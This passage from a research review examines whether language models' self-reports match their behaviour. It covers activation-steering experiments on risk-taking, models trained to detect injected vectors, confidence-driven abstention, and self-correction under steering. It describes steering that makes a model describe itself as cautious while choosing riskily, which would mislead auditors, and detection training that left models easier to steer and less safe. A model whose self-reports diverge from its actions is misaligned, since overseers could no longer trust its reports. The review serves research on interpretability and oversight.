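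A false self-description can test whether the model compares the text with information about itself. It should be as long as the true one, because unrelated prose also changes a model's choices. A true description of a model that gambles mostly pushes it toward choices it already makes, so the effect is hard to see. Researchers could avoid this by training one model to gamble and another to play safe, then testing each model with each description. If both models moved toward whichever description they read, the text would be determining their choices regardless of its accuracy. A model that resisted only the false description might be checking it against what it knows about itself, or its trained habit might just be hard to overcome. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could also test a plain instruction to make the choices in the false description. If the habit is hard to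 overcome, the model should resist the instruction too, but if the model is checking accuracy, it should resist only the description.

The Quine Test comes close to both controls, since a description from another model is usually at least partly wrong about the model reading it. But the prompt in the main tests did not name an author. Fidelity also measures only how far a model's choices move from its usual ones, so two descriptions could lower it equally while leading to quite different choices.

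When asked for a 500-word description that would make another system behave as it does, Gemma 4 31B included an instruction to deny having preferences. With this text in its own prompt, Gemma gave a usable answer in 163 of 440 attempts, four for each of the 110 questions. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small each gave 394 usable answers with the same text. Gemma may have given the text more weight because it described Gemma, or it may be more likely than the others to follow an instruction to deny having preferences. Giving Gemma the same text under another model's name would help distinguish these explanations.

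## Experiments in which self-report and behavior come apart inside the model

A self-description in a prompt is text, so a model may follow it as an instruction. Researchers can avoid this by changing the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik and colleagues added the same vectors to models' activations while the models answered questionnaires and while they made risky choices. Most of the vectors changed either the answers or the choices, but not both. In another study, researchers trained models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. Some models became very good at this, but the skill did not help them resist the vector.

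### Two tasks and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. None had special training to gamble.

In one task, the card game from their earlier work, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and a burst wipes out the earnings. The model says in advance how many times it would pump.

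The researchers did not sample answers. They read the probability that the model assigned to each possible number and calculated a score, which for the card game was

log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

The balloon score compared the upper and lower halves of the allowed number of pumps in the same way.

For self-reports, the researchers used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, which never mentions risk. People who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less agreeable, conscientious and neurotic, so the researchers combined the five scores, counting the first two positively and the other three negatively. They also used a questionnaire about 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The models saw each item on its own, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

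### Where the vectors came from

The researchers built vectors with nine methods, most of which contrasted a model's average activations under two conditions. The methods fell into four families based on those conditions.

Two methods used task instructions. One contrasted "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with an instruction to be extremely cautious. The other contrasted a stated intention to seek gains in the game with a stated intention to avoid losses.

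Two methods used the model's choices and no description of risk. The researchers gave the model card games with different odds and stakes and ranked the games by how many cards it tended to turn over. They then built vectors by comparing its activations in games where it turned over many cards with those in games where it turned over few. They built similar vectors from the balloon task.

Three methods used descriptions of risk-taking people that mentioned neither task. For example, one pair of descriptions contrasted someone who goes skydiving without hesitation with someone who avoids dangerous sports. The last two methods used broad personality profiles, such as outgoing, impulsive and calm, with no reference to risk.

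To steer a model, the researchers changed its activations h at every token, in alternate layers across the middle of the network:

h′ = h + ασv

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, σ is how much the activations normally vary along v, and α is the dose, usually 1. They ran each test once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and measured the vector's effect by the difference between the two scores, which they call the swing.

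Almost any disturbance to a network's activations can shift its answers a little, so the researchers also steered each model with eight random vectors and divided every swing by the standard deviation of the random swings. A vector passed only if its average swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. Each average covered 20 variations in system prompt, steered layers and vector construction. With that many measurements, even an effect of a fraction of a card would have passed a simple test against zero.

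### Different vectors for reports and choices

The two families built from descriptions of people, either risk-takers or broad personality types, changed what the models said about themselves. They exceeded the control in 31 of 40 self-report cells, where a cell is one combination of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 behavioral cells. The vectors built from the models' choices changed behavior but not self-reports, and only the task instructions changed both.

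| Source of vector | Behavioral cells that cleared the control | Median swing in behavior | Median swing in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The results for the trait descriptions bear most directly on self-regulation. If a vector made a model represent itself as a risk-taker, and that representation governed its choices, the model should have turned over more cards in the card game. Even at eight times the usual strength, the trait vectors' average effect on behavior stayed within the range of the random vectors. At twice the usual strength, two of the trait vectors made Qwen more cautious in the game.

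Steering with these vectors had a weaker effect than putting the same descriptions in the system prompt, so any change in behavior might have been too small to detect. The researchers therefore tested the prompts too. At the usual dose, a prompt typically changed the models' answers about 11 times as much as the matching vector did, but the trait descriptions still mainly changed self-reports. Behavior accounted for a median of 15% of their combined effect on reports and choices, compared with 51% for task instructions.

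However, the vectors may have changed the models' answers without changing any self-representation. One vector came from text that the models wrote while playing a bold or a cautious character. The bold character was disorganized and spontaneous, yet steering toward it raised self-reported conscientiousness along with every other Big Five trait. The vector seems to have made the model more willing to claim traits in general, rather than more likely to see itself as a gambler.

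The models may also have had no settled attitude to risk for a self-representation to describe. Without steering, their reports and choices agreed in 29 of 48 comparisons, not reliably better than chance. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link between report and behavior that is weak in ordinary models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing these models' self-reports need not change their choices, but weaker evidence about models fine-tuned on risky choices.

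### What the choice vectors may represent

The vectors built from the models' own choices had the largest effect on behavior, but they may not represent an appetite for risk. A model probably turns over more cards when few of them carry penalties, so the vectors could represent something like "this deck is favorable". A person who thinks a deck is safe will also turn over more cards without thinking of herself as a risk-taker.

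The vectors mostly failed to transfer between tasks, which supports this reading because a general preference for risk should have affected both. On average, they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task. For example, switching between the two directions of one vector from the balloon task changed the odds of a high number of pumps by a factor of about 5, but the odds of a high number of cards by a factor of only 1.03.

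This could also explain why the result differs from the fine-tuning experiments, in which a single vector trained on many kinds of risky choice changed self-descriptions as well. Those choices had risk in common, whereas the card games also shared a deck, a set of rules and a number to report.

### Many cards or more risk

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since their vectors changed both reports and choices. But "flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to choose a large number as well as to take risks. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more vectors from features such as wording, quantity and answer format. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Neither sentence mentioned risk, yet this vector changed choices in the card game about one and a half times as much as the order to take maximum risks did.

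The researchers then removed the components along these 12 directions from each instruction vector. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their original effect on behavior (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), which no longer exceeded the control's at any dose, but about two-thirds of their effect on self-reports. The choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behavior. Most of the instructions' effect on behavior came from quantity cues, since removing only the directions for large and small quantities cut it to 43% of its original size.

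This may not all have been a shortcut. In the card game, players take more risk by turning over more cards, so a model that really intended to take risks would also represent a large number of cards. Removing that part of the vector could remove some of the intention too. The researchers acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. Still, the result shows that the instruction vectors are poor evidence for a general attitude to risk that shapes both reports and choices.

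### How separate the directions are

The vectors that changed self-reports pointed in very different directions from those that changed behavior. Pairs of vectors that affected different outputs were nearly perpendicular, while pairs that affected the same output had an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher.

Two directions being nearly perpendicular proves little by itself, because random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, roughly the size of these models' activation vectors, have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.013. A small overlap can also matter a lot. Removing the wording cues shortened an instruction vector by about 5% but reduced its effect by 59%.

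The researchers therefore tested whether the effects depended on the overlap. When they removed any component along the self-report vectors from the choice vectors, 92% of the effect on behavior remained. The instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behavior after the same procedure. So both sets of vectors change behavior mostly through components they don't share with the self-report vectors.

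Ablation gave a less clear result. The researchers removed directions from the model's activations in every layer, instead of editing the vector before adding it, so that later layers could not use those directions either. When they removed the directions of the choice vectors, which hardly affect self-reports, the instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-reports. The researchers report this dependence but do not interpret it.

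Another ablation suggests a possible reason for such results. Removing the 12 wording and format directions from the activations eliminated the effect of steering on self-reports, while removing 12 random directions did not. A model may need those directions to turn any internal change into a number on a scale. If so, reports and choices share some later processing that may have nothing to do with risk or the model's view of itself.

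### Setting the report against the choice

If separate directions change reports and choices, a researcher should be able to push them in opposite directions at once. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed a behavior vector B with a self-report vector S, both scaled to length 1:

v = normalize[(1 − β)B + sβS]

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and "normalize" means rescaling the result to length 1. The mixture should push both outputs in the same direction when s = +1 and in opposite directions when s = −1, for example by making a model turn over more cards while describing itself as more cautious.

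The matching mixtures moved both outputs in the same direction in about 91% of cases. With the sign of S flipped, the mixtures moved report and behavior in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% in OLMo to 89% in Qwen. Making a model more cautious in its reports and riskier in its choices was about as easy as the reverse. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire would badly misjudge a model in the first of these states.

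These results rule out a single direction u being responsible for all the effects. If it were, B and S would both lie along u, and subtracting one from the other would only give a longer, shorter or reversed vector on the same line, so the two outputs would still rise and fall together.

The mixtures add less evidence than the percentages suggest. Because B mostly affects choices and S mostly affects reports, adding B and subtracting S should separate choices from reports unless the two vectors interfere with each other. The researchers also left out the results for the risky-activities questionnaire in Qwen and OLMo, because the self-report vectors did not raise its scores in those models. Including those results lowers the overall rate from 77% to about 70%.

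Giving more weight to the self-report vector raised the rate at which the outputs moved in opposite directions from 66% to 87%, but reduced the average effect on the card game from 42 control units to about 9.

Some evidence suggested a link between self-report and choice. A few behavior vectors also shifted self-reports in the same direction, and with these it was harder to move the report the opposite way. In the card game, for example, one such vector in Ministral produced opposite movement on the Big Five questionnaire in only 41% of cases. Across all the vectors, each extra control unit of this side effect was associated with a rate of opposite movement about 4 percentage points lower. A mechanism that kept models' behavior in line with their self-reports might produce this kind of resistance, but so would a vector that happens to affect both outputs.

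### Noticing a vector without resisting it

A model might do better if it could tell when someone had secretly altered its activations. In Nelson and Narens's terms, noticing the change would be monitoring, and using that information to protect the answer would be control. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to notice such changes, then tested whether the models could protect their answers.

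They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by asking a model to "Tell me about" the concept, recording its activations, and subtracting its average activations for 152 everyday words. They added the vector at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and asked questions such as "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is it?" Fine-tuning taught the models to name the concept. Some training examples contained no vector or a random one, so the models also had to learn when to say no. In others, the prompt suggested the wrong concept.

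The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 121 new concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B detected the vector in 95.5% of cases, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B had the lowest detection rate, 43.3%. None of the seven models reported a vector in the main control tests, which didn't contain one.

In Gemma 2 9B, detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched the one the training method would have produced for the same concept. The detection rate was at least 64% when the cosine between the two was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% when it was below 0.3, even though the vectors were the same length. The models had therefore not learned to detect anomalies in general.

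To test resistance, the researchers paired the correct answer to each of 150 trivia questions with a plausible wrong one. They steered five of the models toward the wrong answers at six strengths. The table shows the average share of trials in which a model gave the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce.

| Model | Vectors noticed after training | Steered to wrong answer before training | Steered to wrong answer after training |
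|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B was also less safe than the original on a benchmark of harmful requests, even without steering.

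### Why detection may not have helped

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the network produces the report and the answer along different paths. They added vectors for different concepts at layer 28 of Gemma and tracked the change each one caused through layer 41, the last layer. The changes initially pointed in different directions but gradually turned toward a shared "detection" direction. Their average cosine with that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

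They then fitted a simple formula to predict what the original vector would have become by the last layer. Adding the predicted vector directly at that layer, with no vector earlier on, gave the model a 0.50 probability of reporting a detection, the same as steering it in the usual way. Adding the original vector there gave 0.33, little more than adding random noise did. This is good evidence that the rotated signal causes the report.

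According to the researchers, the network converts this signal into a verbal report but does not use it to cancel the vector's effect on other answers. This is consistent with the signal being strongest in the last layer, where little computation remains to correct anything. However, the mechanism tests measured only what causes the report. A more direct test would be to strengthen or remove the detection signal while the model answers trivia questions and check whether its answers change.

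The training also did not reward the models for using the signal, only for saying that a vector was present. Answering correctly in spite of a vector was never rewarded. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think that resistance probably needs its own training objective. Even if such training worked, it would show self-regulation only if the resistance depended on detection, because a model could learn to give steady answers without detecting the interference.

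The increase in wrong answers under steering is harder to interpret because training for detection damaged the models. Gemma was the worst affected. Its score fell from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics and from 73.9% to 51.1% on a broad test of knowledge. It also had the largest increase in wrong answers under steering. A model that recalls facts less reliably may be easier to steer toward a wrong answer, whether or not it can detect the steering.

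The untrained models also had an advantage because under strong steering they often produced nonsense, which did not count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, so steering could have succeeded in at most about 45% of trials. The trained models stayed fluent and more often gave the wrong answer clearly. The researchers also extracted separate steering vectors for the trained and untrained versions. They matched the vectors' lengths, but one set may still have been more effective.

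A comparison with models fine-tuned for just as long on an unrelated task would show how much of the increase came from training in general. Another check would be to repeat the steering test with a weaker adapter. With the adapter at 70% strength, Gemma still detected 77% of vectors, and its mathematics score recovered to 66.5%. If this version were still easier to steer than the original, damage from training would be a less likely explanation. The study shows that a model can report interference well even when it resists it poorly, but it does not show that learning to report interference makes resistance worse.

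### What steering can reveal about normal operation

Steering shows that a vector can change a model's output, but the model may normally produce that output in another way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a successful steering vector a control handle. To claim that the model itself uses the vector in its computation, researchers need further evidence, such as the vector having the same effect in new settings. The choice vectors in the risk study largely failed that test when the researchers moved them from the card task to the balloon task.

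Adding a vector could change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one unit in a late layer outputs max(0, x + y − 3), where x and y measure two features of the text and neither exceeds 1 in normal use. The unit then always outputs zero and has no effect. If a researcher adds a vector that raises x by 2, x + y can reach 4, and the unit starts to influence the answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways and warns that they can undermine claims about how a network normally works.

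Researchers can check whether steering moves the activations to states they would reach without it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the change that a vector makes with the change that a matching difference in the input would make. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), researchers try to avoid the problem by fitting a curved surface to a model's ordinary activations and steering along it, whereas adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line that may leave the surface. In the risk study, scaling each vector by the activations' normal variation kept the size of the change reasonable but did not guarantee that the resulting combination of activations was normal.

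Even if every vector acted through the model's normal pathways, changing reports and choices separately would not show that they arise separately when the model runs without intervention. One internal state could produce both, and a vector that acts only on the path from that state to the report would change the report without affecting the choices.

The same problem limits the evidence against self-regulation. The trait vectors may have changed how the models answered questions about themselves without changing a self-representation upstream of those answers. Apart from wording cues, no family strongly changed both outputs, which makes a shared attitude to risk less likely in these models. But nine methods cannot cover every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a self-representation might not correspond to a single direction.

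The risk study also covered only one narrow trait in small models, and each choice was a single number rather than a series of actions with consequences. The balloon results are less certain than the card results because the models rarely answered with a number alone, so the score reflects only about 4% of the probability. The very large effect of task instructions on the risky-activities questionnaire is also uncertain, since dividing by the random swings did not make the four models more comparable there.

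Questionnaires and risk tasks are also only weakly linked in people. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioral tasks agreed poorly with the questionnaires and with each other. Part of the gap in the models may therefore come from the tasks, which might measure how someone plays a particular game better than they measure a general willingness to take risks.

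## Experiments in which a model's internal monitoring changes its behavior

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained models could report a vector in their activations without resisting it. In other experiments, a signal about how a model is doing on its current task seems to affect what it does next. The best evidence comes from models that decide whether to answer a question, and from a model that stops and restarts its answer after researchers push it off topic.

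### Confidence and the decision to answer

In a four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

In the first, the models had to pick one of the four answers, and the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the chosen answer. The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers rescaled them until they roughly matched the models' accuracy on a separate set of questions. The models could not yet abstain, so this measure could not simply reflect a decision to abstain.

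The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, so it was only somewhat more likely to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong.

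The researchers then tested how well first-phase confidence predicted abstention in the second phase. They fitted the formula

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and difficulty is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly with the options in varying order. GPT-4o's confidence was a much better predictor of abstention than difficulty, the question's wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

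The formula also gives each model an implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's threshold at about 77%. This figure is uncertain, because the coefficients they published for a simpler version of the formula, which uses only confidence, imply about 56%.

In the third phase, they steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could access, on 500 of the questions. Without steering, the model abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These are large effects for a vector scaled to at most 6% of the activations' usual length.

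In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and to abstain if it was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds made the models abstain more, and first-phase confidence still helped predict which questions a model would answer. The table shows how large an increase in the threshold, in points, was offset by a one-point increase in confidence. A model that weighted the two equally would score 1.

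| Model | Abstention in second phase | Implicit threshold | Weight of confidence against instructed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 |

The models followed the instruction only roughly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

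A model that compares its confidence with a threshold could produce these results, but so could a model that makes no such comparison. A strict instruction could make such a model more likely to abstain, while strong evidence for an answer could make it less likely to. Together, these two effects would produce much the same results.

### How much of the steering effect is built in

Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident, or by making it more willing to answer at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate these two effects. It estimates how much an intervention changes an intermediate variable and how much that variable changes the outcome, then multiplies the two.

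Steering affected abstention mainly by changing the model's margin, which is the probability of its best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Each unit of steering raised the margin by 0.11, and each unit of margin lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded values gives −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. A change in policy, meaning a different rate of abstention at the same confidence in the best answer, accounted for another 26%.

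However, an analysis of these definitions suggests that part of the result is built in. Gemma always gave the most probable option. It therefore abstained exactly when its margin was negative, and calibration does not change which option is most probable. If m is the margin without steering and M is the change that steering produces, then

the model abstains when m + M < 0

Without steering, Gemma's average probability was 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. At those values the margin is 0.12, so the model will abstain if steering lowers the margin by more than 0.12. The analysis finds that changes in the margin explain abstention, but this result was almost guaranteed. A vector that only made the abstain option, "5", more probable, without affecting confidence, would also lower the margin, and the analysis would count much of its effect as a change in confidence.

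The steering vector has a similar problem, since it may represent how close the model is to abstaining (choosing "5") as well as how sure it is of its answer. The researchers built the vector by contrasting questions with large and small margins. In the high-confidence group, the average probabilities were 0.64 for the chosen answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-confidence group, they were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model was close to abstaining.

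Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the vector would not just separate right answers from wrong ones, and they balanced the positions of the chosen answers. When they controlled for difficulty, the share of the effect that ran through the margin was still about 71%. These checks rule out other explanations, but the probability of abstaining is still part of both the vector and the margin.

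The researchers recognized a similar problem in the fourth phase. Confidence measured after the threshold instruction correlated so strongly with GPT-4o's abstentions (−0.91) that they concluded it already reflected the decision, so they used first-phase confidence to predict abstention instead. The same reasoning counts against measuring the margin while the abstain option is available. A cleaner test would build the vector from first-phase activations, check that it changes confidence when the model must answer, and only then add the abstain option. Kumaran and colleagues built it from second-phase activations because they wanted to steer the signals the model uses when it can abstain. That aim is sensible, but using the second phase makes the two explanations harder to separate.

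The steering also did little to improve Gemma's judgment about which questions to skip, though it made the model much more cautious. When the steering changed from the strongest push toward high confidence to the strongest push toward low confidence, wrong answers fell from about 43 to 14 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from about 50 to 20.

Even with these reservations, the study is stronger evidence than a match between reports and behavior. First-phase confidence is free of the overlap with abstention, and it predicted abstention in all four models. Steering then showed that a state related to this confidence can change Gemma's behavior. It remains unclear whether the model monitors its confidence and acts on it, or abstains simply because no other option is probable enough.

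### Verbal confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tried to address this with a second measure. They showed each model the question and its answer from the first phase, and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-point verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This requires the model to assess its own answer instead of only choosing one.

These ratings were worse than the calibrated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Yet the ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. If abstention depended only on how strongly the model favored its first-phase answer, the ratings should have added nothing, unless the probabilities were a noisy measure of that preference.

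The written ratings can't have caused the abstentions, because the models gave them in a separate conversation. At most, both depended on a shared internal state. The researchers found some evidence for such a state in Gemma. They could predict the calibrated probability from the model's activations just before it answered, along with much of the variation in the ratings that the probability did not explain. They propose that the network represents confidence more richly than the two measures show.

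This proposal is plausible, but the researchers steered the model along the margin, not along whatever distinguishes the ratings from the probabilities. The only evidence that verbal confidence plays a separate role is therefore that it predicts abstention. An unmeasured feature of the question, such as an unfamiliar name, might make a model both rate its answer lower and abstain more often. Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with a separate process of self-evaluation but do not establish one.

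### A model that corrects itself under steering

Noticing that an answer has gone wrong and repairing it demands more of a model than the single choice to abstain. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this ability by steering models toward an irrelevant topic throughout their answers.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some features correspond to recognizable topics. The researchers asked the model 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet, and boosted an unrelated feature at every token. They set the strength of the boost so that another language model rated the first attempts about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

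In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was boosted. The model began its answer with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, even though the steering never stopped. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still included a stray reference to optics.

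Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted 7.4% of its answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in each of the four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering caused the restarts. The count excludes answers that returned to the topic without an explicit restart.

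To look for internal signals behind the restarts, the researchers compared activations for answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 features. On average, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part of a corrected answer as in answers that needed no correction, and 2.1 times as active after the correction.

McKenzie and colleagues then ablated the features while steering the model. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features that were about as active did not reduce either rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happened when they were ablated. The features don't simply detect off-topic answers, since about half were equally or less active when the answer didn't match the question. On 20 new questions, ablating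 all 26 features reduced recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three answers.

Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to self-regulation. The question sets a standard for the answer, the model's output departs from it, and the model changes its later output to reduce the difference while the disturbance continues. In Anscombe's terms, the model corrects its performance rather than only its description. A model that only tracked what it was doing might write "I seem to be discussing body positions" and keep discussing them.

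### What triggers the correction

A model could detect that its answer is off topic by monitoring its internal state or by reading what it has already written. To separate these two possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into the model's turn in a new conversation, without steering. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the copied text, versus 2% to 3% in a comparable set of steered answers. About 95% of the corrections made without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% of those made with steering.

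The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, without a special mechanism for detecting steering. The 26 features may be part of how the network processes that text. This makes the restart less like introspection, but it may still be a form of self-regulation. A writer who rereads a paragraph and fixes a digression is correcting herself, even though an editor could also have noticed it.

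The model's ability to stay on topic afterwards is harder to explain. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared the text after each correction with two other steered continuations. On a separate relevance scale, steered answers that started from scratch averaged 8.7, and those that started with a relevant passage as long as the text after the correction averaged 30.4. The model's own text after a correction averaged 54.5. Having relevant text in the context window therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

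McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may provide especially useful context, or that the act of correcting may activate other mechanisms in the network. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because a correction counted as a recovery only if the later attempt was better, whereas the continuations used for comparison could turn out well or badly. To find out whether the self-report matters, researchers could delete "Wait, I made a mistake!" from the context and see whether the rest of the answer gets worse.

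The researchers could easily make the models announce corrections more often. When instructed to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4%, and recovered in 14.8%, up from 3.8%. About half of its restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B also restarted more often after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of self-correction, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The phrase "Wait, that's not right" is therefore weak evidence that a model can repair its answer.

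### Controlling internal activations on request

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can directly report and change their activations. It adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it.

The researchers ran sentences describing moral and immoral behavior through Llama and Qwen models. For each sentence, they averaged the activations h at one layer over all the tokens and measured how far the average pointed along a chosen direction w:

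a = w · h

The researchers labeled a sentence 1 if its value of a was above the median and 0 if it was below. A prompt then showed the model a series of sentences with their labels. In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the first of two control tasks, the model had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. In the second, the researchers supplied both the sentence and the label, and the model had to shift its activations toward the label while processing the sentence.

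The models could report and control their activations along some directions. They did better with more examples, with directions that had a clear meaning, such as morality, and with directions along which the activations varied a lot. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a simpler form of control in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Claude models were told to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the word's vector more closely than usual in both cases, but the match was stronger when they were told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to the direct instruction.

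These experiments show that a prompt can change a model's activations without changing the sentence it writes. But this can happen without the model monitoring its activations. Almost any text in a prompt affects how the network processes later tokens, and even mentioning aquariums is likely to make the concept of aquariums somewhat active. To show control based on monitoring, the model would have to detect that its activations were too low and then raise them. In Ji-An and colleagues' control experiments, the model had only one attempt, so it could not use the result to adjust them.

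Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant, because an internal state affected how the model responded to its own output. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's turn, and Claude later disowned it as an accident. When they also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude's response seems to depend on an earlier internal state as well as the visible text. But the vector might only make "bread" seem to fit the conversation, without the network representing that it had planned to write the word.

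### The relabeled control

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass the neurofeedback reporting task without monitoring anything. If the chosen direction represents morality, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" will usually get different labels. The model can work out from the examples that 0 and 1 stand for moral and immoral, then classify the new sentence by reading it.

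To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels before finding the direction. This produced a direction in the model's activations that no longer stood for anything recognizable in the sentences. Accuracy in two Llama models fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. For directions based on the main patterns of variation in the activations, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the vectors for individual words, taken before the network had processed them in context, and it predicted the labels about as well as the model did.

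They found a similar problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, models predicted labels that depended on whether their activations favored a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt. Classifiers that saw only the vectors for the names involved predicted the labels about as well as the models did, or better.

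The relabeled control is good evidence that the reporting results don't require access to internal states, but weaker evidence that models have no such access. A direction fitted to random labels may capture something the network never uses, and people also learn neurofeedback more easily when the signal follows their brain's usual patterns of activity. A model might be able to monitor a meaningful state such as confidence but not an arbitrary one.

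Singh and colleagues did not run a relabeled version of the control tasks. They argue that a model asked to produce a "moral" activation could write a moral sentence, as it could for any prompt that asked for one. This explains the first control task well but the second less well, because in the second the model does not choose the words. Even so, a label in the prompt could still affect how the network processes the sentence that follows. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a later study that tests control directly, likewise concludes that the earlier positive results do not rule out superficial mechanisms.

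Singh and colleagues also think that private access would not be enough for introspection. A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal activations, but nobody would say that it is introspecting on them. They think introspection requires a second process that represents the first and can fail separately from it, for example when a model answers correctly but is wrongly unsure of its answer. Self-regulation does not have to meet this standard, because the corrections in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment can work even if the model only reads its own text. But without a separate process, it is harder to say that the behavior changes because of information about the model rather than about the question or the text.

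### Signals about a task and descriptions of a model

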